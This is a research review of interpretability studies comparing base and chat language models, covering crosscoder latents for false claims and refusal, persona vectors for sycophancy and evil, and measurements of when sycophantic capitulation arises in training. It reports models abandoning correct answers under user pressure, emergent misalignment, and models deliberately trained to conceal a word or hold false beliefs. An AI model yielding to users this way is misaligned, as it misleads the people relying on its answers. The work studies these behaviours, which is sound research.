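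BatchTopK is also biased toward shared features. For example, a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, outranks one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues chose the latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but the extra ones were more affected by decoupling.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

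To measure how much these latents matter, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat directions of a chosen set of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting predictions with those of the unaltered chat model on 512 chat interactions, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

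Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens, where the two models differ most. Relative norm was a useful guide to which latents closed this early gap in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where the 1,588 highest-ranked latents closed 50% of it and the next 1,588 closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest relative norm did no better than those ranked below them.

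Most of those 1,588 latents do not meet the chat-only cut-off, so it is unknown how much the strict set of 134 contributed. Over whole responses, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference than the part it reconstructed. Because the upper layers always came from the chat model, the test leaves out anything that post-training changed there.

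Much of the difference arises at template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on these tokens. Using the real chat activations at template tokens and base activations everywhere else closed the gap about as well as using the top 1,588 latents did.

This is a possible confound because a base model may process an unfamiliar template badly. An earlier replication on the same models, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, used plain speaker labels because the official template often broke the base model. A latent that is active mostly on template tokens may therefore reflect the chat model's familiarity with the format as well as a new concept.

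### Latents for false claims, missing information and refusal

Minder and colleagues interpreted chat-only latents by reading the text that activated them most and then testing their guesses on prompts they wrote. Several of these latents concern honesty or refusal.

| The latent is active on | Relative norm | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
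| a false statement by the user | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.33 | 16% |
| the same, but more strongly on template tokens | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 48% |
| a request that leaves out needed information | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 25% |
| a question beyond the information the model has access to | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 39% |
| a request for harmful instructions | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 27% |
| sensitive content in general | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.15 | 48% |
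| a refusal the model has just given | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 97% |

The latent for questions beyond the model's information is fairly specific. It was strongly active when the user asked for the current price of gold, but inactive when the user asked what determines that price. It also responded to a question about how the Giants had played the day before, but not to one about who the Giants are. It therefore differs from the known-entity features Ferrando and colleagues found in the same base model, because those depend on whether a name is familiar.

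The latent that activates just after a refusal did so even when the researchers had the model refuse to say where Paris is. It apparently tracks the refusal itself, whether or not the request was harmful.

Steering gives some causal evidence, but the published examples are about refusal. Minder and colleagues added latents to the chat model's activations over the question "How do I make cheese?" The latent for harmful instructions made the model decline at first and mention safety precautions. Another latent, active on insults to a nationality or a sex, made it warn against stereotypes. In both cases the model then discussed cheese. Similar examples for the false-statement latents would show whether they lead the model to correct the user.

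### New features or old ones with a new use

The error ratios in the table are all close to zero, so complete shrinkage can't explain these latents. The reconstruction ratios also pass the test, but most are well above zero. The false-statement latent's ratio of 0.33 could mean that the base model has the feature at a third of the strength, or in a third of the cases. It could also come from overlap with unrelated features, since models store more features than they have dimensions.

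By this measure, the refusal-just-given latent is the best candidate for a feature that chat training added, with a ratio of 0.06. However, it activates almost entirely on template tokens, where the base model's activations may be unusual anyway. The latents for missing information and false statements are weaker candidates.

Even a ratio of zero would not show that chat training added a feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Both models share each latent's activation, so if chat training makes an old direction active on new inputs, the crosscoder needs a separate latent for those inputs. This latent is chat-only although its direction is old.

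This does seem to happen in the L1 crosscoder, where 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents had directions with a cosine above 0.9. The two latents in about 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some were almost never active together. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine above 0.9 with any latent whose relative norm was below 0.6. The honesty latents are therefore not near copies of any base feature in the dictionary, but they could still combine several base features or reuse one that the dictionary missed.

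The false-statement latents probably build on information inherited from the base model. Du and colleagues found that truth directions from base models work in chat models, and Laubrock's probes detected truth information in base models that didn't use it in their answers. Chat training may have connected this information to a new signal that the user is wrong. Researchers could test this by fitting a probe for false user statements on the Gemma base model, with the dialogue in plain text. If the probe succeeds, the chat model inherited the information, even if the direction in the chat model is new.

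### Smaller changes and different architectures

The BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents specific to the later model after medical training or further reinforcement learning. Either this training added no features, or the crosscoder missed them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes. A rarely active feature contributes little to the total error, so common shared features take up the available latents.

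Their version adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations:

difference loss = ‖ (h_tuned − h_base) − Σ fⱼ · (dⱼ_tuned − dⱼ_base) ‖²,

where the sum covers only the 80% of latents that they set aside for differences. They also include answers by both models to the same kinds of prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data. They tested ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, including some trained to believe false facts and one trained to conceal a word. In each, they found latents that changed the trained behaviour when used for steering, which existing crosscoders failed to do comparably well.

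Kassem and colleagues also steer the base model with each latent to test whether the direction already has an effect there. The same test on Gemma's honesty latents would help separate inherited directions from new ones.

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They reserved some latents for each model by fixing the other model's direction at zero. On simulated data with known answers, this recovered more of the features that only one model had, but usually with more false positives. Because the design sets these directions to zero, a zero direction is not evidence that the other model lacks the feature. They tested for that separately by translating the feature into the other model with a fitted linear map and checking whether steering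 had the same effect there.

The shared latents can also be used to convert a direction in one model into a direction in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a sycophancy direction from Llama, found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average produced sycophantic replies much like Llama's. The two models apparently represent sycophancy in similar ways, but both had been through post-training, so the similarity could come from pretraining or post-training. Since neither model descends from the other, this kind of comparison can't show when a feature appeared in training.

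### Crosscoders across pretraining checkpoints

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time from the same training run. They did this for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model. They chose checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or activations. For Pythia, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

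To attribute a latent to a stage, they measured its effect on subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. The score is log P(wrong verb) − log P(right verb), and a latent's effect is the rise in this score when its activation is set to zero, which they estimated from gradients. Its share at each checkpoint is

share at c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all three checkpoints.

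If a latent's effects are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.13, its shares are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65, so it belongs mostly to the last checkpoint.

In Pythia, many early latents responded to particular word pieces, while later ones responded to broader grammatical groups. A latent for plural nouns that denote people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A latent for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", had shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82 at the same points. Accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but the features behind the behaviour kept changing after that. OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period. In BLOOM, features for single languages gave way to features shared between languages.

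The shares use absolute values, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another would look shared. Bayazit and colleagues also trained with an L1-style penalty. They measured effects instead of relying on the lengths of the directions, but decoupling could still split a lasting feature into two latents that each seem specific to one stage.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained one crosscoder on 32 Pythia checkpoints and tracked each feature's growth by the length of its direction vector. Some features existed in the randomly initialised model and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and lasted for most of the run. Directions changed so much around that step that those from before and after were almost perpendicular, so a probe fitted later in training would probably miss a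 feature's earlier form.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that depend on wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Much of the rise that Ravfogel and colleagues saw in that model's signal for true and false context occurred in these two periods. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect when each latent was active. Probe error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length of the latent's direction, so this length is a reasonable measure of how readable a feature is.

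*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to study categories of meaning rather than grammar. It found that features for these categories appeared at distinct points in training and above certain model sizes.

Even for grammar, dating a feature by the model's answers can place it too late. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a crosscoder to the output weights of Pythia checkpoints and found that these weights reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. In small models trained from scratch, raising only the output weights' learning rate closed such gaps sooner. The delay is largest early in training, so it matters less for features that form later.

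### What a run on honesty features would need

These checkpoint studies dealt mainly with grammar, word categories and simple patterns, and none tested for features like those in Gemma's chat model. A crosscoder can learn a latent for false user statements only if its training text contains enough of them. Bayazit et al. and Ge et al. used general pretraining text. To study honesty features, researchers would need to add dialogues with false claims, missing details and unanswerable questions, in a plain format that early checkpoints can process.

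Measuring effects as Bayazit and colleagues did would also require questions that have one right and one wrong next token and whose wording gives no clue to the answer. The model must be able to answer them at several checkpoints. This requirement is harder to meet than it is for grammar, because Elhelo and colleagues found that true-or-false judgement became reliable only late in OLMo 3 7B's training. Before that point, a latent could exist but have no measurable effect, so researchers would also need to fit probes on the same activations.

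OLMo 3 7B would be a good choice because one crosscoder could include checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training, SFT, DPO and RLVR. Ge and colleagues note that memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so choosing six or seven may be more practical than using all of them. Training with BatchTopK and applying latent scaling between neighbouring checkpoints would guard against false onsets. If a latent for false user statements first appeared during mid-training, the instruction data in that stage would be the first place to look. If it appeared only after SFT, researchers could search the SFT conversations for examples of the assistant correcting a user.

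## OLMo 3 and Apertus: directions for sycophancy and other traits early in pretraining

The crosscoder studies of pretraining dealt mainly with grammar and word categories, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed sycophancy and three other character traits (evil, impoliteness and humour) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They computed a vector for each trait as a difference of means. By about 13 billion tokens, these vectors could raise the model's scores on three of the four traits. The researchers also steered the finished chat model with vectors from pretraining, and concluded that post-training draws out traits that already exist. Steering alone can't establish that conclusion, but the early date for the vectors is fairly secure.

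### Extracting a persona vector from a base model

A persona vector is a direction in activation space along which a character trait varies. In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed a method for finding these vectors in chat models. They use one system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to ask the model to show a trait, and another to ask it to show the opposite. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations over the two sets of answers.

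Base models haven't learned to follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used third-person descriptions of a character called Alex instead. In one description for sycophancy, Alex has "an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him", while in its counterpart he prides himself on intellectual honesty. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence for the model to continue, such as one about a friend who asks Alex whether a business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes.

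Five pairs of descriptions and 20 openings gave 100 combinations per trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it expressed the intended character, and the researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both. They then computed the difference in mean activations over the generated tokens at one layer.

To steer a model, the researchers added a vector whose length was a fraction c of that model's average activation length. If the average were 8 at an early checkpoint and 40 at a late one, c = 0.5 would give vectors of length 4 and 20. They used c = 0.5 at every OLMo 3 base checkpoint for all traits except humour, for which they used 0.3.

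They measured the effect on 20 new openings with no description of Alex's character. The model wrote ten continuations of each, with and without steering, and the effect is the difference in average trait score.

At five checkpoints, they also steered with two controls, a random direction and a difference of means computed after randomly reassigning the labels "trait" and "opposite". Both had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger. Adding an arbitrary vector of the same size therefore can't explain the results, but steering toward something related to the trait still could.

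### Onsets for the four traits

No trait yielded a vector at 4.2 or 8.4 billion tokens. At the next checkpoint, 12.6 billion tokens, three traits did, and all three vectors steered the model they came from. This checkpoint is 0.22% of the way through pretraining, according to Moskvoretskii and colleagues. In the table, an effect counts as significant if p is below 0.05.

| Trait | First significant effect | Significant at every base checkpoint from | Effect at 12.6B tokens | Effect in final base model |
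|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6B | 29.4B | +9.7 | +16.5 |
| Sycophancy | 12.6B | 126B | +12.1 | +16.2 |
| Impoliteness | 12.6B | 12.6B | +16.9 | +38.1 |
| Humour | 29.4B | 2.97T | no vector | +5.3 |

The choice between the first two columns matters most for humour, which emerges either 0.5% or 49% of the way through base training, depending on the column. The p-values are also not corrected for the number of checkpoints tested. A strict correction would move the first significant effect to 29 billion tokens for evil and 38 billion for impoliteness, both still within the first 1% of the run.

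Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that a trait forms earlier if it is common online and simple to express. They write that steering toward evil reaches its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but the effect roughly doubled between 12 and 29 billion. Humour may also seem to form late partly because they steered toward it less strongly. It was easier to steer in Apertus, so the order in which traits form may not hold for other models.

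### Sycophancy's own curve

The sycophancy vector had a significant effect at 12.6 billion tokens, but then failed the test at four of the next six checkpoints.

| Tokens | Effect on sycophancy score | p |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6B | +12.1 | 0.005 |
| 21.0B | +8.8 | 0.186 |
| 41.9B | +20.9 | 0.003 |
| 83.9B | +7.6 | 0.121 |
| 126B | +12.9 | 0.016 |
| 415B | +42.5 | <0.001 |
| 2.97T | +13.6 | 0.042 |
| 5.93T (end of pretraining) | +30.4 | <0.001 |
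| 6.03T (end of mid-training) | +36.2 | <0.001 |
| 6.08T (final base model) | +16.2 | <0.001 |

Much of this variation is probably noise, because the last three checkpoints cover less than 3% of training, yet their effects differ by up to 20 points. One vector per checkpoint and 20 test openings are enough to show that steering usually worked, but not that sycophancy peaked at 415 billion tokens.

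It is also unclear whether the early vectors capture sycophancy or something simpler. Moskvoretskii and colleagues publish examples from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens. In one, Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. Without steering, Alex replies, "I guess it's a good thing that we have this new process." With steering, the text drifts to how happy Alex's clients are and how they "loved him". The judge gave the steered text 79 out of 100 for sycophancy, although the unsteered reply is closer to what the manager wants to hear.

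This could happen if the vector mostly represents praise and good feeling. The texts used to build it differ in vocabulary as well as in Alex's character, so their average activations reflect both differences. Neither control addresses this, because a direction for cheerful text is not random, and shuffling the labels removes differences in wording along with all other differences between the texts.

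Human raters agreed with the judge on 27 and 28 of 30 pairs of sycophancy examples, but each pair had one example scored below 20 and one above 70, so subtler cases remain untested. A better test would use factual questions where pleasing someone requires a false answer, as in Huang and Cai's behavioural tests.

The kind of sycophancy in the extraction texts also changed over training. GPT-4o labelled the texts for emotional validation, indirectness (avoiding a direct response to a problematic view), and accepting a premise without challenge. Emotional validation was rare throughout. Indirectness declined during pretraining in OLMo 3 but not in Apertus.

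### Why 0.22% is an upper bound

This method can produce a vector only if the model can write coherent text that expresses the trait. At 8.4 billion tokens, OLMo 3's attempts at sycophancy were still incoherent, and its attempts at evil were coherent but did not express the trait. A direction could therefore have existed at either of the first two checkpoints without yielding a usable vector. If the effects at 12.6 billion tokens are real, the direction first appeared at or before that point.

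Even in a finished model, failure to extract a direction is weak evidence that the direction is missing. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a case where the standard method could not extract a direction from a model, but the direction could be recovered by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned version. Researchers could run a similar test for the evil direction by adding the vector extracted at 12.6 billion tokens to the checkpoint at 8.4 billion, which already writes coherently on those prompts.

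Researchers could also stop relying on text that the early checkpoint writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed directions for a Gemma 2 base model by having it process responses written by the chat version. An early OLMo 3 checkpoint could process a later model's text in the same way, but the resulting directions might reflect only word choice, which even an untrained model can detect.

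*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers a way to reduce this problem. The model processes the same response twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Since the response is identical, the difference between the activations must come from the descriptions. Running the same comparison on an untrained model as well would show how much of that difference comes merely from the descriptions' wording.

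### How far the directions moved

The vectors' cosine similarity to their final versions rose steadily from about 0.3 at the earliest checkpoint, and vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were always very similar. Most of the movement happened early, although the sycophancy vector moved less than those for the other traits on a two-dimensional map.

A cosine of 0.3 may overstate how much the trait itself changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted two more vectors for evil from the final base model, one by having it continue dialogues and the other by having it continue short stories. These vectors and the original had pairwise cosines below 0.5, even though all three came from the same model.

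Each of the three vectors could still steer the other formats. They raised the evil score by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points, averaged over tests with descriptions, dialogues and stories. Several rather different directions can therefore increase the same trait. By contrast, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with another judge produced nearly the same vectors, with cosine similarities of at least 0.93 for all four traits.

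### Early vectors in the finished chat model

Qian and colleagues had already steered AmberChat with a truth vector taken from halfway through pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried steering OLMo 3 Instruct with vectors from much earlier in pretraining.

| Trait | Vector from 12.6B tokens | Vector from 2.97T tokens | Vector from final base model | Instruct model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
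| Evil | +0.1 | +4.8 | +11.3 | +19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +4.7 | +11.1 | +7.1 | +20.1 |
| Impoliteness | +0.8 (not significant) | +6.3 | +9.6 | +20.6 |
| Humour | no vector | +1.3 | +1.2 | +8.6 |

The evidence for early transfer is strongest for sycophancy. Fourteen of the 15 base-model vectors had a significant effect, and the earliest was about two-thirds as effective as the one from the final base model. For evil, the earliest effect was statistically significant but only 0.09 points on a 100-point scale. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect until 2.97 trillion tokens, about halfway through base training.

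Post-training can also reduce the effect of steering along a direction that still exists in the model. The evil vector from 29.4 billion tokens into pretraining raised the score by 11.9 points in the SFT model, but by only 2.9 after DPO and 1.4 after RLVR. The earliest sycophancy vector had a similar effect at all three stages (+3.2, +4.3 and +4.7), although the +3.2 was not significant. The amount of sycophancy the models show without steering, however, changes at DPO.

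For sycophancy, the Instruct model's own vector was almost three times as effective as the one from the final base model, with the same layer and coefficient. Either post-training changed the direction that works best, or a vector from stories about Alex works less well on chat replies. (The comparison for impoliteness is less direct because the researchers used a different layer and a stronger push for the base-model vectors.)

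The random and shuffled controls covered only base checkpoints. Running them on the Instruct model would matter most for the smallest transfer effects. Adding a direction for cheerful text that isn't sycophantic would also help.

### What Apertus adds

The earliest Apertus 8B checkpoint that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. Their replication on 15 checkpoints can therefore test whether persona vectors exist early and persist, but not whether they appear as early as they do in OLMo 3.

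At the first checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, the evil and impoliteness vectors worked, with effects of +10.9 and +22.9 points. The sycophancy vector raised the score by 8.5 points, which was not significant (p = 0.068), and steering first clearly worked for sycophancy at 630 billion tokens. But the sycophancy vector from the first checkpoint raised the final base model's score by 16.1 points, so the direction was apparently already present at 210 billion tokens.

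Sycophancy vectors from later in pretraining transferred well to the chat model. Their effects were at least +16.8 from 2.94 trillion tokens onward and +29.8 at the end of pretraining. Vectors from earlier checkpoints had erratic effects, with +30.5 at 1.68 trillion tokens and +0.2 at 2.1 trillion. Evil vectors had much less effect on the chat model, and even the one from the final base checkpoint had an effect of only +4.5.

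OLMo 3 and Apertus use different training data and tokenizers, so sycophancy directions that form in pretraining and still work after post-training are probably not unique to OLMo 3.

### Whether post-training selects traits or builds them

Moskvoretskii and colleagues take their results as support for a broader theory. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a chat model's sycophancy comes from a trait the model first learned in order to predict how people write and speak.

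A later blog post on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) states the theory more strongly. It says that post-training "does not build new personas" and cites the OLMo 3 experiments to support the claim that the space of personas forms early and persists. The paper found that the benefits of a persona written into pretraining data depended on later training that tied it to the assistant.

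The steering results don't establish that the Instruct model uses an old direction when it flatters a user unprompted, because the model could respond to steering along that direction without otherwise using it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) add in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful steering vector may mix several concepts or bypass the model's normal computation.

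Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, demonstrated the gap in two cases. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical activation change when the models did these tasks normally. Vectors shortened to a natural length had little effect.

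Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered more moderately, using a sycophancy vector about half as long as a typical activation. But an activation also encodes topic, grammar and other things, so the natural difference between sycophantic and honest text could be far smaller than that. They could test whether this matters by steering with the vector at its original length, which their scaling discards.

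Other evidence for inheritance doesn't depend on steering. Lu and colleagues computed directions for 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, in Gemma 2 27B. The roles differed along nearly identical main axes in the base and chat models. However, both models processed the same responses, so some of the agreement may come from the text.

An inherited axis can acquire a new function during post-training. Steering chat models along the leading axis affects whether they identify as the Assistant, while in base models it mainly promotes helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches. This fits the idea that post-training refines an existing character, but it also shows that the changes can be substantial even when post-training is said to "elicit" that character.

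A direction that predates post-training may still come partly from earlier chat models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a persona axis shared by base and chat models as "predating post-training" rather than strictly inherited from pretraining, because recent pretraining text may include the output of aligned models. An early onset in OLMo 3 doesn't rule out this influence, because the first 13 billion tokens could already include such text.

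The general claim also fits other features less well. OLMo 3's refusal direction only weakly resembles its precursor in the base model, and researchers using crosscoders found latents specific to Gemma's chat version. Evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour are common in human writing, so they are the traits most likely to exist before post-training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training creates some representations, and that researchers may overlook the new ones if inherited ones are easier to interpret.

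Removing a direction would be a stronger test than adding it. Nadaf did this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while studying emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data leads to harmful answers on unrelated topics. When Nadaf removed a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the effect wasn't limited to persona. The directions came from an already post-trained model, so the result doesn't show when they formed.

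OLMo 3 would allow the same test with directions from known points in pretraining. Researchers could take the sycophancy vector from the checkpoint at 12.6 billion tokens, remove it from the Instruct model's activations and measure how often the model still agrees with users who are wrong. If sycophancy fell by more than it did after removing a random direction or one for cheerful text, and accuracy on neutral questions stayed the same, the finished model would be relying on a direction that formed in the first 1% of pretraining. If sycophancy didn't fall, the model might still rely on a later version of the direction, so researchers should also test the vectors from the final base model and the Instruct model.

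## Sycophancy: which training stage produces it

Researchers can use a sycophancy vector to push a model toward flattery after 13 billion tokens, but this doesn't show that the model gives in to users without that push. Five papers from August to November 2026 measured sycophantic behaviour itself at different training stages, and their results conflict even for the same model. In OLMo 3 7B, one team saw a sharp rise in mid-training, another saw one at DPO, and a third argued that most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training began. The tests differ in whether the user states an opinion, doubts an answer or names a wrong one, which explains much of the disagreement.

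### Capitulation before post-training

Huang and Cai provide the broadest evidence that yielding starts early. They test 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages (training paths that end in a released model). In each trial, the model reads a first-person account, such as one from someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They write the assistant's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The capitulation score is how much more often the verdict changes after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

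In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of pretraining to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data was added to the training data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first public checkpoint and showed no trend over the next 52 checkpoints. In Apertus 1.0 8B, capitulation stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

Part of the jump in OLMo 3 comes from the model changing its verdicts less often after the neutral remark. At the end of pretraining, it changed 46% of the planted verdicts after that remark, and a score of 0.59 is possible only if that figure had fallen to 41% or less. But deference also rose over the same interval, and that measure doesn't depend on the neutral remark because it compares the model's verdicts after the user states one opinion or the other.

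The rise in deference seems specific to dialogue. Deference hardly changed as mid-training began when the user gave an opinion with the question, before any answer. Huang and Cai observed the rise using plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which they chose because the early checkpoints failed the comprehension questions in the chat template. Instruction data may have taught the model to treat text with these labels as a conversation in which the assistant responds to the user.

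Across 29 lineages, post-training then raised capitulation in some and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11. In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation fell in the Instruct model and rose in the Think model, by about 0.15 or less. Huang and Cai conclude that in most lineages post-training adjusts the amount of capitulation but doesn't create it.

A suggestion in the prompt may influence a model much earlier. Huang and Cai cite *Learning to be fooled*, an anonymous 2026 submission that tested OLMo 2 7B at 25 pretraining checkpoints. A suggested answer began to sway the model within a few billion tokens. The model had not first given its own answer, so the test did not measure whether it would abandon one.

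### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can yield equally often but on different questions. For each of 240 accounts, Huang and Cai measured how much disagreement raised the log-odds of a changed verdict. They then tested how well a checkpoint's pattern predicted the released model's pattern, beyond what the checkpoint's answers without pressure already predicted:

improvement = 1 − (error using the pattern as well) / (error using only answers without pressure).

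Tülu 3 8B is a chat model that the Allen Institute built from Llama 3.1. Its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while a model that other developers post-trained from the same base removed only 19%. Base models removed a median of 3% across the 29 lineages. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the SFT checkpoint removed 53% and the DPO checkpoint removed 92%.

The peanut account shows how far two such models can differ. An opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's Instruct model, although both start from Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor looking for a released model's weakest points should therefore look at its previous training stage. For Tülu 3 70B, the 20% of questions that most affected the DPO checkpoint matched the final model's list with a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a differently post-trained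 relative and 0.20 expected from random choice.

Little training separates a DPO checkpoint from the final model, so some resemblance is expected, but closeness alone doesn't explain the result. Neighbouring pretraining checkpoints in the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 families predicted little of each other's patterns, with median improvements between 0.01 and 0.13. The base model also predicted 33% to 94% of the remaining variation in the five OLMo 3 RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO. SFT and DPO apparently have a large effect on which questions a model yields on, even where they have little effect on the total.

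### A suggestion in the prompt and an objection in conversation

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that these two kinds of pressure expose behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In each of forty templates, a speaker named one of the options. The speaker could be the user, a professor or a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and the wording ranged from a bare mention to insistence.

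A suggestion changes an answer only if its influence outweighs the model's preference for that answer. Yao and colleagues therefore measure both:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to its own answer and 10% to option B, a lead of ln 8, or 2.08. After the suggestion "I think the answer is B", the probabilities become 60% and 30%, and the lead falls to 0.69. The suggestion's push is the drop in the lead, 1.39, but the model's answer stays the same. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so a released model can change its answer less often than its base model even when a suggestion reduces both leads by the same amount. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models at equal leads.

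All the base models moved toward answers suggested in the prompt, and they already moved further for some sources than for others. In ten comparisons between sources, such as a professor and an unreliable stranger, the base models and their released descendants showed the same order in 196 of 200 cases across the datasets. Some of the movement is simple priming. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, and in base models an unreliable stranger's endorsement had about the same effect as that sentence.

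The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three usable base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty. Released models gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers and 6% to 52% of their most certain ones. Tülu 3 gave in most often after SFT and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2 gave in more often after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR.

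The objection was much more effective when it named an alternative answer. "I think the answer is B" changed between 12% and 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply. OLMo 2 changed all of its most certain answers at every post-trained stage. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception, changing only about a quarter of its most certain answers.

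Yao and colleagues conclude that deference comes from pretraining and capitulation from post-training. This seems to contradict Huang and Cai, who found that base models capitulated even to bare challenges. The number of options could explain much of the difference. When the only options are "wrong" and "acceptable", doubting one implies the other, whereas doubting one of four options leaves three possible answers.

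Results from Yao and colleagues support this explanation. The base models they tested kept their answers less often on a dataset with two options, and Llama 3.1's base model changed about half of its answers when the user named an alternative. Base models may also change a verdict more readily when researchers wrote it than when the models produced it.

### The rise at DPO in OLMo 3

The strongest evidence that preference training increases sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 models in their study had answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways without suggesting a different one, for instance with "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." OLMo 3 7B abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers after SFT, 31.6% after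 DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. The researchers did not test how often answers changed after a neutral remark, so these rates may include some answers that would have changed anyway.

About half of the 260,000 preference pairs in this DPO stage come from a method called delta learning. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, so the answers differ in quality without anyone having to judge them. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 selected answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised the rate to 38.1%, and training on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised it to 21.1%.

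Blank and colleagues explain the effect with the reward in DPO's loss. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best separates the two sets is

log( p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y) ),

the log of how much likelier an answer is under the first model than under the second. Training toward this reward makes the model more like the first writer and less like the second wherever the two differ, possibly including situations that the pairs don't cover. Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers in the same test and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%, so sycophancy is one such difference.

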